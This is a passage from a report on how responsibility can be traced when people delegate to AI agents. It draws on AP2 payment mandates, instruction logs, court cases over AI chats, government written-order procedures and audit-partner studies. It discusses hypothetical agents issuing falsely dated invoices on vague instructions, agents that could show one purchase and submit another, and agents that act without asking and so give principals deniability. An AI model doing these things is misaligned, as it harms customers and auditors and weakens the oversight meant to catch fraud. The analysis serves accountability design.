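Payment companies have developed signed authorisations furthest. Google released the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases by AI agents and donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards. The Alliance announced the donation on 28 April 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, and Mastercard contributed a related framework called Verifiable Intent.

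Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user authorises a purchase through two linked documents, a Checkout Mandate covering what the agent is buying and a Payment Mandate covering how the user pays. Each starts open and is later closed. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that an open mandate records the user's goals and constraints, such as a budget, before there is a particular basket. A closed one authorises a specific amount for a finalised checkout.

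Suppose the sales manager asks a shopping agent to buy a present for the purchasing officer of a large customer, and the agent finds a watch for $1,900. If the manager is at his screen, the purchase runs roughly as follows, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*:

1. The agent fills in the closed mandates and passes them to the "Trusted Surface", a part of the software that contains no AI. It shows the manager the purchase and collects his signature.
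2. The agent sends the signed Payment Mandate to the company that holds his payment details, and to the card network if there is one. They check it and return a credential for the payment.
3. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, who checks that the basket matches the one it created and starts the payment.
4. The merchant and its payment processor issue receipts, which either side can produce in a dispute.

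Keeping AI out of the signing step matters for the same reason as keeping the agent away from the log. An agent that controlled the screen could show the manager one purchase and submit another. If the manager later says that the agent chose the watch without asking him, the merchant can produce the manager's signature on that watch at that price.

The manager could also sign in advance and leave. Google gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets as soon as they go on sale. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, an open Payment Mandate can set a budget, a range of amounts, the permitted payees and payment methods, a range of dates, and how often the agent may buy. The manager might allow client gifts of up to $2,000 each until December. The agent finds the watch in November and closes the mandates, which then carry what Kaushik calls "the user's (or agent's)" authorisation.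 The merchant can prove that the manager signed the limits and that the watch fell within them, but not that he saw the watch.

That will usually satisfy the merchant, which wants to know whether it can keep the money. PayPal tells developers that mandates give merchants "dispute-grade evidence", a reasonable claim for this kind of dispute. But the customer's compliance officer would ask whether the manager meant to bribe somebody, and a signed $2,000 limit is as consistent with buying a gift hamper as with paying a bribe. AP2's own summary promises "non-repudiable proof of intent", but the signature only prevents the user from denying that he signed certain terms. If those terms are broad, his intention is still open to argument.

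### When the log preserves a vague goal

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform or whether the instruction has implicit limits, and whether the agent should go back to the user for consent along the way. Even a perfect log of the instruction, hashed and signed, would not answer either question. The signature would stop the user from denying that he gave the instruction, but he could still claim that he meant the agent to make the money honestly.

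The log's usefulness therefore depends on what happened before anyone wrote an entry. Each row of the table below adds something to the row above.

| What the log holds | What the sales manager can still claim |
|---|---|
| The vague instruction and the 14 invoices | He meant the agent to bill finished jobs |
| A question about September dates, answered "use your judgement" | He left an accounting detail to the agent |
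| His approval of "quarter-end invoicing" | He approved invoicing and knew nothing of false dates |
| His approval of a prompt that names the false date | He did not read the prompt |

He can make the claim in the last row only if his other approvals look equally careless, which the log would also show.

A log of vague instructions does become more useful when the same thing happens repeatedly. Suppose the agent sends the manager a summary every quarter that mentions the early dates, and he never objects. An auditor starts with a 15% belief that he wanted them, as in the first section's calculation for a log of the vague instruction alone. Assume that a manager who wanted the false dates would stay silent 90% of the time, and that an honest but careless one would miss the line and stay silent 60% of the time. Each silent quarter then multiplies the odds against him by 1.5:

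| Silent quarters | Auditor's belief that he wanted the false dates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 37% |

With the other figures from that calculation unchanged, the scheme is no longer worthwhile when attribution exceeds about 27%, so two silent quarters would be enough. Real evidence would build up more slowly because the quarters are not independent: a manager who skips the summary once will probably skip it again. The calculation also assumes that the agent reports plainly what it did. If its summary says only "revenue target met", the manager's silence is not evidence, however many quarters go by.

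### Legal duties to keep records

Few laws require a company to keep the kind of record described here. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

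These duties have not started. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

A sales manager's invoicing agent would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class. A recruiting agent would fall inside it, but Article 12 mostly describes the purposes of the logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system. It prescribes detailed contents only for remote biometric identification. A company could plausibly comply by logging which candidates the system scored and when, without keeping the message in which a manager asked for "people who'll fit in here".

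American financial rules are older and apply to firms whatever software they use. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers, to keep business communications for at least three years. A firm that keeps them electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or maintain an audit trail from which it can recreate an altered or deleted record, which is close to what a hash chain with a backup provides. The rule was written with letters and emails in mind, but a cautious firm would also treat typed instructions to an AI agent as business communications.

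For other public companies, the main duty is to keep books that reflect transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. The early-dated invoices would breach this duty, but because it concerns the accounts, it does not by itself require the company to keep the instruction "get this quarter's number up". A separate criminal law forbids destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, so a manager who wipes the log once investigators are on their way may face more serious liability for that than for the invoices.

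### AI conversations in court

Courts can also use conversations as evidence when nobody designed them for that purpose. In March 2026, Vice Chancellor Will decided *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), a Delaware dispute in which a chief executive had asked ChatGPT how to avoid a payment.

Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. The contract left the studio's founders and chief executive in operational control and allowed Krafton to dismiss them only for cause. By May 2025, Krafton forecast that the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, would trigger a payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared looking like a "pushover". When a colleague warned him that dismissing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and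 might bring a lawsuit, he consulted ChatGPT, then complained to her that it had also begun to answer that the payment was difficult to cancel.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal or take over the studio. In case no deal was possible, ChatGPT also recommended presenting the dispute to the public as one about quality and fans' trust, securing the rights to publish the game, and preparing legal materials, including a log of all communications. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message to fans on the studio's website, kept the studio from publishing the game on the sales platform Steam, and sent the founders a legal letter. On 1 July it dismissed all three leaders, giving as its only reason that they meant to release the game too early. After the studio's former owners sued, Krafton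 replaced that reason with others, which Will called pretextual. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the period for earning the payment, and left any damages for a later phase.

Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about cancelling the payment. The court knew about that chat because he had described it to his colleague on Slack, and the court had the strategy because he had shared it with Krafton's head of strategy. This is a good argument for keeping the log where the principal can't delete it.

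The passages on the strategy quote what ChatGPT wrote, not what Kim typed. A plan proposed by a chatbot is weak evidence of what the user wants, since the chatbot may have added the worst parts without being asked. This plan was damaging because Kim passed it on and his company carried it out. An auditor reading the invoicing agent's log should likewise distinguish what the agent suggested from what the manager adopted.

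The case is a limited precedent for deniable delegation. People, not an AI agent, locked the studio out, and a court can find a breach of contract without proof of bad intent. The court also had 1,538 joint exhibits to draw on, including blunt Slack messages. When the head of strategy wrote that a takeover might be easier, Kim replied, "Set a date". Law firms still drew a lesson from the AI chats. Mayer Brown's commentary (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) is titled *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, and Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warned executives that their prompts may become evidence and may not be privileged (protected from disclosure).

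A month earlier, a federal court in New York had ruled on privilege in a criminal case. Prosecutors accuse Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, lying to auditors and falsifying corporate records. He pleaded not guilty. After he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude, without any suggestion from his lawyers, to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they arrested him. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged because he had entered information from his lawyers into Claude and later gave them the results.

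In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff rejected the claim that attorney-client privilege protected Heppner's exchanges with Claude. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff thought the claim failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were also not confidential, because the privacy policy that Claude's users accept lets Anthropic collect what they type, train on it, and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question, but held that it depended on whether Heppner sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. A related protection, for material that lawyers prepare for litigation, did not apply because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

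Some commentators had argued that typing into a chatbot is more like using an online word processor than talking to somebody. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people, such as a client and a licensed professional. *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, a commentary from the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, also defends the ruling. But the law is not settled, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that another court reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco* at about the same time. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) cautions that the decision applies ordinary privilege rules and does not mean that using AI always forfeits protection. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use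 Claude.

The ruling settles only whether prosecutors may read the documents, not what the documents prove. It matters little to the sales manager, because "get this quarter's number up" is not a request for legal advice and nobody would call it privileged. It would matter if he had asked a chatbot beforehand how auditors detect early-dated invoices. That question would probably be far more specific than anything he told the invoicing agent, because someone who wants useful advice has to describe his problem.

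### The privacy objection

A log complete enough to expose the sales manager also records his honest colleagues' instructions, which may mention a customer's illness, a row with a supplier or a bad idea they dropped a minute later. The court rulings make this worse for them, because others can demand a record once it exists. Rakoff cited a January 2026 order from the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In that order, another judge held that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to an AI platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business.

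Signed authorisations also create a privacy risk. In the design by South and colleagues, one identity provider handles the sign-ins for every service an agent visits, so it can see where the agent goes and build a profile of its user. They describe this as a potential single point of surveillance.

Most of the replies involve recording or revealing less. Infosecurity Magazine argues that an agent that summarises public documents doesn't need the same records as one that can move money or send messages to outsiders. By the same reasoning, a company could log the instructions that lead to invoices, payments and outgoing emails, but not the conversations in which staff think aloud. It would lose the occasional incriminating question, but most of the unlogged conversations would be harmless, and clarification requests and confirmation prompts would still produce a record of the acts that matter.

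A hash chain can also keep its contents private by holding only the code of each text, with the texts themselves in encrypted storage that an auditor opens when there is a dispute. The company can then delete an old text without breaking the chain, since the code remains. The software has to add a random string to each text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could compute the code for a short text such as "yes" and look for it in the chain.

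For signed authorisations, South and colleagues suggest giving the user a different pseudonym at each service, so that services can't easily combine their records about the user, or using credentials that reveal only the facts each service needs. A bank might learn that the agent may spend up to $500 and nothing about its other tasks. They concede that the pseudonyms make the system more complex, and that such credentials would need further work to support functions that existing sign-in systems handle, such as cancelling a permission. AP2 divides information between the parties to a payment for similar reasons.

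Deleting records early protects privacy, but it also helps a principal who wants to hide something. If the company deletes its instruction texts after six months, the minimum under EU rules, the manager's September messages are gone by the end of March, and an audit that begins in April will find a chain of codes without the texts. A company could keep the texts behind consequential financial acts until the auditors have signed off the year's accounts, and delete everything else sooner. It should also give the key to somebody who doesn't gain from the sales figures. A sales director who shares in the bonus has little reason to open the file on the false dates, and may have reasons to read the other files.

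## Written orders in government

An instruction log records a principal's words but can't make him give clearer orders. Some governments have tried to get clearer orders from their ministers and senior officials. Under the four procedures below, an official who receives a doubtful order asks about it or waits, the superior confirms it in writing, and the document establishes who is responsible for the result. The procedures thus combine a clarification request, a confirmation prompt and an instruction log. The principal is a minister, a president or a senior official, and the agent is a human official with a career to protect.

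### Britain: ministerial directions

The most senior civil servant in a British government department, its permanent secretary, is usually also its accounting officer, the person who answers to Parliament for how the department spends money. Ministers decide policy. The accounting officer checks that the spending is within the department's legal powers and budget, that it is proper, that it is good value, and that the department can carry it out. The government's page *Ministerial Directions* describes the procedure for a proposal that fails one of these tests:

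1. The accounting officer raises the problem with the minister, to see whether they can resolve it.
2. If the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the accounting officer asks for a formal written direction.
3. The minister signs it, and the official then carries out the policy. Responsibility for the decision passes to the minister, as Gavin Freeguard of the Institute for Government, a think tank, explains.
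4. The Treasury and the head of the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, receive copies. Since 2011 the government has published directions unless there is a reason for confidentiality.

Peter Riddell, when he ran the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary wants a written direction as protection when a parliamentary committee starts asking questions. So a minister who tells an official to "find a way" to fund a favourite charity may get a written question back, and must then sign an order for that payment or drop the idea.

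No single official series covers every year, so the counts below come from the parliamentary record Hansard (1999), a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2015), the government's page, and Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*.

| Period | Directions | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 to February 1999 | 28 | Those reported to the Treasury, which until December 1994 did not require reports of value-for-money cases |
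| 2005 to 2015 | 27 | All those issued |
| 2011 to 2014 | 0 | Those published |
| 2018 | 7 | All those issued |
| 2019 | 5 | All those issued |
| 2020 | 19 | All those issued |

The gap from 2011 to 2014 is weak evidence that publicity put ministers off giving written orders. It began just as publication became normal, as one would expect if publicity had that effect. But a new government had also taken office in 2010 and was cutting spending, and publicity may have put officials off asking for written orders. The numbers later rose under the same publication rule.

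The 2020 peak is little evidence of misconduct either. Most of that year's directions concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, when nobody could show that the schemes were good value. In April 2025 the permanent secretary of the business department asked for a direction to take control of British Steel's blast furnaces because he could not vouch for the decision's value or feasibility, although he agreed with it. *British Steel* (Markson, 2025) reports that the direction let officials act quickly. The procedure benefits if officials also ask for directions from ministers they trust, because a request then does not imply an accusation.

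The best evidence that written directions change ministers' conduct would be cases where a minister backed down rather than sign one. Tim Durrant, also of the Institute for Government, writes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them about a policy. That is plausible, but nobody can check it. The Treasury told Parliament in 1999 that it kept no central record of formal dissent unless it led to a direction, and Prospect's *No minister* notes that nobody knows how many directions officials have averted by persuasion. The published figures leave out cases where the prospect of signing stopped the minister.

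Officials can also avoid the procedure by not asking for a direction. Prospect warns that asking may damage a permanent secretary's career, whereas ministers rarely suffer for giving a direction, even a bad one. In 2016 the National Audit Office raised concerns that officials had not sought directions for several projects with serious value-for-money risks, including a failed reorganisation of fire service control rooms. Another case is Kids Company, a children's charity with a charismatic founder and friends in government. Martin Stanley's guide, also titled *Ministerial Directions*, describes officials who repeatedly voiced concerns but gave way to pressure, and who insisted on a direction only for a last payment, soon before the charity collapsed.

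Ministers can keep a direction confidential. The accounting officer must then show it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and explain why, according to a November 2024 Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024, and in March the Treasury declined to say.

The procedure has had consequences when people outside the department used the record. In 1991 the head of Britain's aid administration objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because he thought it was very poor value, and the foreign secretary overruled him in writing. The National Audit Office reported on the dam in 1993. Campaigners then sued, and in 1994 the High Court ruled the aid unlawful.

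### Germany: the duty to object

In Britain the duty falls on a few dozen accounting officers and concerns money, whereas German law requires every civil servant to object to orders whose legality they doubt. The rule for state officials is section 36 of the law on their status, reprinted by the schools authority of Saxony-Anhalt, the Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt. Section 63 of the federal civil service act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, is the parallel rule for federal officials.

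The rule makes officials fully and personally responsible for the legality of what they do at work. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must say so without delay. If the superior insists and the doubts remain, the official must take the matter to the next superior. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is not responsible for it.

This protection does not cover an act that violates human dignity, or one that the official can recognise as a crime or a regulatory offence. A confirmed order would not excuse a bookkeeper in a German ministry for falsifying accounts. Like a clarification request, the procedure is meant for doubtful cases.

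The official can demand written confirmation, but the superior need not write anything unless asked. An official who accepts confirmation by phone may find it hard to prove later, which leaves the superior some deniability. Escalation also requires an order to object to. A superior who remarks that it would be nice to see these applications move faster has not clearly ordered anything unlawful.

There appears to be no public count of objections, so it is hard to tell whether the duty prevents unlawful orders or mostly protects officials afterwards. Fewer people see an objection under the German procedure than under the British one, because it normally stays inside the hierarchy. The strength of the German procedure is that someone other than the person who gave the order provides a second opinion.

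### The United States: presidential findings

A covert action is an operation to influence events abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. American officials planned for deniability from the start. A 1948 directive called for operations to be planned so that, if they were discovered, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". This deniability could also shield a president from Congress. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to assassinate foreign leaders. Officials had discussed the plots in hints and euphemisms, and the committee could not establish which presidents, if any, had authorised them.

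By then Congress had passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, which barred the CIA from spending money on a covert operation unless the president found that the operation was important to national security and told Congress about it. The encyclopedia entry *Presidential finding* describes the aim as making responsibility clearly attributable to the president. But the amendment did not require a written finding.

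The Iran-Contra affair exposed the weaknesses of this arrangement. Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold missiles to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and some of his staff used the proceeds to arm the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua. In November 1985 the CIA helped with a missile shipment for which there was no finding. According to the national security adviser, John Poindexter, Reagan signed one that December retroactively approving the shipment. On 17 January 1986 he signed another, authorising further transfers, and did not tell Congress. Several months later the Senate's intelligence committee, still unaware of the missiles, obtained a promise, recounted by the Congressional Research Service (2006), that it would be notified before the CIA first supplied significant military equipment in an operation.

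When the press exposed the sales in November 1986, Poindexter tore up the December 1985 finding. He later told Congress he had wanted to spare the president embarrassment. He also testified that he himself had approved using the money for the Contras and had deliberately not asked Reagan, so that the president could deny knowing about it.

A finding signed after a shipment cannot stop it, and an adviser who holds the only signed copy of a finding can destroy it. Better paperwork would solve both problems, but it would not have helped with the Contra money, because Poindexter never asked the president about it. He acted on what he thought the president would want, and not asking protected the president. An AI agent that is confident of its principal's wishes and acts without asking gives the principal the same protection, even if it has no motive to do so.

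In 1987 Reagan issued a directive requiring written findings and forbidding retroactive ones. The Senate Intelligence Committee considered a bill with similar rules during the next two years, and Congress finally enacted them in 1991. Conner, in *Intelligence Oversight*, describes the act as the first significant legislation of its kind in more than a decade. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, responds fairly directly to what went wrong:

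- The president must make the finding in writing. In an emergency, staff must record the decision at once and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
- A finding cannot approve anything that has already happened, apart from that emergency exception, and cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or a statute.
- It must name every agency that takes a significant part and state whether outsiders will take part or provide money.
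- Congress's two intelligence committees normally receive the finding before the operation starts, and each chairman gets a signed copy. Destroying the White House's copy would no longer destroy the record.
- No agency may spend money on a covert action until there is a finding.

The spending rule resembles a confirmation prompt that the software enforces, since the operation cannot lawfully start without the approval.

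Presidents can still avoid parts of the procedure. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit the finding to eight congressional leaders, but must give written reasons and review them at least every 180 days. A president can also give no prior notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute does not define that phrase. Traditional military activities fall outside the definition of covert action, so an administration that classifies an operation as one needs no finding.

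It is hard to say whether presidents now order fewer questionable operations, because findings are almost always classified and an operation that a president declined to approve leaves no public trace. But the law has demonstrably changed the record, since a president who follows it cannot later claim that his staff acted alone.

### India: oral instructions

In India, a group of retired civil servants led by T.S.R. Subramanian, a former head of the civil service, asked the Supreme Court to make every civil servant record the instructions and suggestions they received from superiors, politicians or business interests. The group argued that much of the decline in honesty and accountability came from officials acting on verbal instructions.

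The All India Services are senior services whose officers work for both the national and the state governments. Under rule 3(3) of their conduct rules, a superior should ordinarily give directions in writing. If an oral direction is unavoidable, the superior must confirm it in writing immediately afterwards. The subordinate must ask for that confirmation as early as possible, and the superior must then give it.

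Few people seem to have relied on the rule. The Department of Personnel & Training's *The All India Services (Conduct) Rules, 1968* includes an April 1988 memorandum noting that officials had not followed similar provisions for central government staff. Those provisions also covered orders that a minister's personal staff passed on orally in the minister's name, which could make it easier for the minister to disown them later.

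In *T.S.R. Subramanian & Ors. Versus Union of India & Ors*, decided on 31 October 2013, Justice Radhakrishnan held for the court that civil servants cannot function on the basis of oral instructions. An official who acts on an oral instruction should record it in the file. Otherwise he takes a risk, because he cannot later claim that the decision was someone else's. The judgment also connected the practice to India's Right to Information Act of 2005, which gives citizens access to government records, because citizens cannot obtain an instruction that nobody wrote down. The court gave the states and territories three months to adopt directions like rule 3(3).

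This puts the pressure on the subordinate, who carries the blame if there is no record, so it helps only if he can safely ask. Radhakrishnan noted that state governments moved officials frequently, at the "whims and fancies" of the executive head, so the court also ordered minimum terms in post. The court refused the petitioners' request for independent boards with outside members to oversee transfers and ordered boards of serving officers instead. That was a cautious choice, since an earlier government committee had found that existing state boards more often than not just formalised their chief minister's wishes.

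There is little evidence that the ruling changed conduct, and little public information about how many states complied or how often officials now ask for confirmation. Governance Now's *SC aligns Art. 32, postings of babus, RTI, paper trail* observed that much of the ruling was already in the rule book, and Subramanian expected the government to dislike it. Government lawyers in India have also relied on oral instructions in court. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court tells govt lawyers to avoid relying on oral instructions* describes a pension case in which the state of Haryana made a submission based on an oral instruction, with nothing in writing. The Supreme Court called this a lapse, but the pensioners still lost, so the lapse did not hurt the state's case.

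### What an AI agent could supply

All four procedures need a subordinate who will hold back. An AI agent has some advantages here because nobody can threaten its promotion or transfer it to a remote district, and it can ask the same question every time. But current agents often carry out dishonest requests, and a principal who finds his agent too scrupulous may be able to switch to another model.

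The agent also lacks the official's motive to ask for written orders. British and German officials ask because they will otherwise take the blame themselves, and the Indian court tried to strengthen that motive. Nobody will dismiss an invoicing agent or summon it before a committee, so its readiness to ask has to come from training, or from a rule that the employer sets and the principal cannot change. A reasonable trigger for asking would be the accounting officer's test in *Ministerial directions*, in which Northern Ireland's Department of Finance describes a parallel procedure. The test is whether the official could justify the activity if asked to defend it.

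The second requirement is a superior who has to answer. An agent can wait for a reply, but waiting puts pressure on the principal only if he has no other way to get the job done. The American spending rule suggests a solution, which is to have the invoicing system, rather than the agent, refuse any invoice dated before shipment until it has a written instruction from a named person. If the sales manager gave that instruction, the German procedure would send the question on to the finance director, who has no stake in the manager's bonus. The agent can write to the finance director in seconds if the employer has given it an address and permission to use it, but a manager who sets up his own agent has no reason to provide either.

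Software could also send the signed instruction to the company's auditors the same day, much as each committee chairman in Congress receives a copy of a finding. But it can't ensure that whoever reads the instruction has the authority to call the manager in and ask why he signed. In the British procedure, Parliament and the National Audit Office have that role. Durrant warns that even their scrutiny weakens when there are many directions at once, and he was writing about a year with 19 across the whole government. An agent that asked for a written order whenever it had a doubt could produce that many in a morning. An employer copying the procedure would have to reserve it for a few kinds of act, such as falsifying a date or paying an official, and use ordinary prompts for the rest.

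## Whether being named and recorded reduces misconduct

A British minister who signs a direction knows that the National Audit Office will receive a copy. When a sales manager types an instruction to an invoicing agent, usually no auditor receives a copy, and the log may go unread until something goes wrong. The log can still help an auditor work out who wanted false invoice dates, but the evidence is mixed on whether it makes the manager less likely to ask for them.

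### When accountability helps

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to someone else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on how it affects judgements and choices. Their 2003 chapter, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, sets out when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

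Philip Tetlock gave a short version in an interview with Government Executive (2017). Most forms of accountability, he said, do not improve judgement. The form that does has four features:

- People know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision.
- They respect the audience they will answer to.
- They do not know what that audience thinks.
- They are not under pressure to justify something they have already said or done.

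The list is based on the idea that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows what the audience wants to hear can adopt that view, and someone who has already taken a position can look for arguments to defend it. A person who can do neither has to imagine what a critic might object to.

These conditions describe careful thinking, which is not quite what a check on misconduct needs. The sales manager can easily see that a September date on October goods is false. If he expects an auditor to read the log and knows that auditors dislike false dates, he only has to conform to the auditor's views. A reader with known views may therefore work well against misconduct if that reader opposes it. If the only reader is a sales director who wants the revenue, conforming means sending the falsely dated invoices.

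Misconduct, like judgement, probably depends on when people learn that they will be held accountable. A manager who learns of the log after giving the instruction can only defend what he did. Accountability can also have drawbacks for honest people. Hall (2015) lists studies that link it to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping of older people.

### Auditors who sign in their own names

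Rules on naming auditors offer a test with careers at stake. A partner at the accounting firm, called the engagement partner, directs the audit of a company's accounts. If only the firm signs the audit report, outsiders may not know who that partner was. Several countries have required the partner to sign or at least be identified, on the theory that people do better work when others can trace a bad result to them. In this report's terms, the rule raises attribution.

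Auditors are supposed to catch misconduct like the sales manager's, though they are not the ones delegating it. An early-dated invoice raises profit before any cash arrives. Accountants call the gap between profit and cash "accruals", and researchers treat accruals that a company's business does not explain as a sign of manipulated accounts.

Britain required audit partners to sign their reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies before and after the rule, and also with American and other European companies. In the first year abnormal accruals fell, and fewer companies met an earnings threshold. Meeting one can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Auditors qualified their reports more often, recording reservations about the accounts, and reported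 earnings became more informative. Audit fees also rose.

The Netherlands had no tradition of partner signatures when it began requiring audit partners to sign their reports. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch companies before and after the rule, and with British companies, which did not adopt signatures at the same time. They found no substantial change on several measures of audit quality. Their statistical tests suggest that they would have detected an economically meaningful effect.

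The United States chose a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, firms have had to name the partner in Form AP, filed with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors. Firms can file the form up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a company's filing, and the report still carries only the firm's name. Accounting firms had opposed requiring partners to sign reports personally, partly because it might expose partners to lawsuits. They mostly accepted the form but predicted that it would not make partners feel more accountable.

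Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year of the American rule. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found some of the same improvements when they compared companies with themselves a year earlier. They then added two comparison groups: companies that had already identified their audit partner in published material from shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. Against these groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant change. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner.

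| Study | Where the partner's name appeared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li, Britain | Signature on the audit report | Better on four measures, higher fees |
| Blay and colleagues, Netherlands | Signature on the audit report | No substantial change |
| Burke and colleagues, United States | Separate form | Better audits, higher fees |
| Cunningham and colleagues, United States | Separate form | Eight of nine measures unchanged |

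The two American studies reach different results mainly because they use different methods. The one with comparison groups deserves more weight because audits may have been improving anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison would include that improvement in the rule's estimated effect.

The British and American results differ by more than chance would explain. Carcello and Li estimated that abnormal accruals fell by 0.041 in Britain. The 95% interval in the American study, using the companies that had already named their partners, ran from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. The American rule could therefore have had a small effect, but not one as large as the British estimate. Chan Li worked on both studies, so the difference is unlikely to come from researchers wanting opposite answers.

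One possible explanation is where the name appears. Signing a report may change how the signer feels about it, much as an honesty oath can, whereas a partner may hardly notice an entry in a regulator's database. *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019) describes a laboratory experiment that supports both naming and signing, though the effects came mostly from participants who were more sensitive to social norms. But Dutch partners' audits did not change even though the partners signed the report itself.

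Another explanation is that American partners already had a lot to lose. The PCAOB can punish them personally, and Cunningham and colleagues note that lawsuits are a greater threat in the United States than in Britain. This doesn't explain the Dutch result either, since Blay and colleagues chose Britain for comparison because its legal and accounting environment is similar to the Dutch one. A weakness of the British study is that the rule took effect soon after the financial crisis, when companies and auditors had many other reasons to be careful. Comparing them with foreign companies removes only part of that problem.

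### Who used the names

Naming an audit partner can add to the pressure on that partner only if somebody uses the name. In the United States, hardly anyone did at first. *Do Investors Care Who Did the Audit?* (Doxey, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) found little sign that investors reacted after firms disclosed partners' names, as measured by trading volume, share-price movements and the gap between buying and selling prices.

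Investors did react once a name was connected with a failure. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by Daniel Aobdia, Vincent Castellani and Paul Richardson, looks at cases where a company had to correct its published accounts. Around the announcement, other companies audited by the same partner, which had corrected nothing, had share returns 0.86 percentage points lower than those of other companies that the correction affected. The drop was larger when the correction was more serious.

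The disclosure that seemed useless in 2017 became a track record over time. Cunningham and colleagues studied only the first year. Partners may have become more careful since, as they saw that investors could connect one bad audit with their other clients, but none of these studies measured whether they did.

How easily people can find the name also matters. *The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure*, a study of Chinese companies, found that share prices responded most to high-quality auditors when companies named them directly, less when investors had to search a little, and not at all when investors had to work the name out from other information. A list of every invoice dated before shipment, with the manager's name beside each, resembles direct naming. An instruction log that an auditor must request from the IT department and read line by line resembles the case where investors had to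 work the name out.

Audit partners' signatures may have had more readers in Britain from the start. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) found that the number of financial analysts following British companies rose after the signature rule, relative to companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, which already required signatures. This is consistent with the idea that the British rule worked because people outside the audit firm paid attention to the signatures, although analysts may follow a company for many other reasons.

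Naming can also make people overcautious. Auditors add a warning to their report when they doubt that a company can stay in business. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that they did this more often after the American rule, and that more of the warnings were false alarms. A named partner has more to fear from a missed bankruptcy than from an unnecessary warning. In the invoicing case, a manager who knows that someone will read his approvals might refuse a legitimate early date, even when the customer has asked the company to hold the goods.

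### Police cameras in Washington

Body cameras create a much more detailed record than a name on a form. Between June 2015 and December 2016, the police department of Washington, DC, randomly chose which of its patrol and station officers would wear them. In *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2017) followed 1,189 officers with cameras and 1,035 without for about seven months in each police district. They published their analysis plan before seeing the data, and two teams ran the statistics separately.

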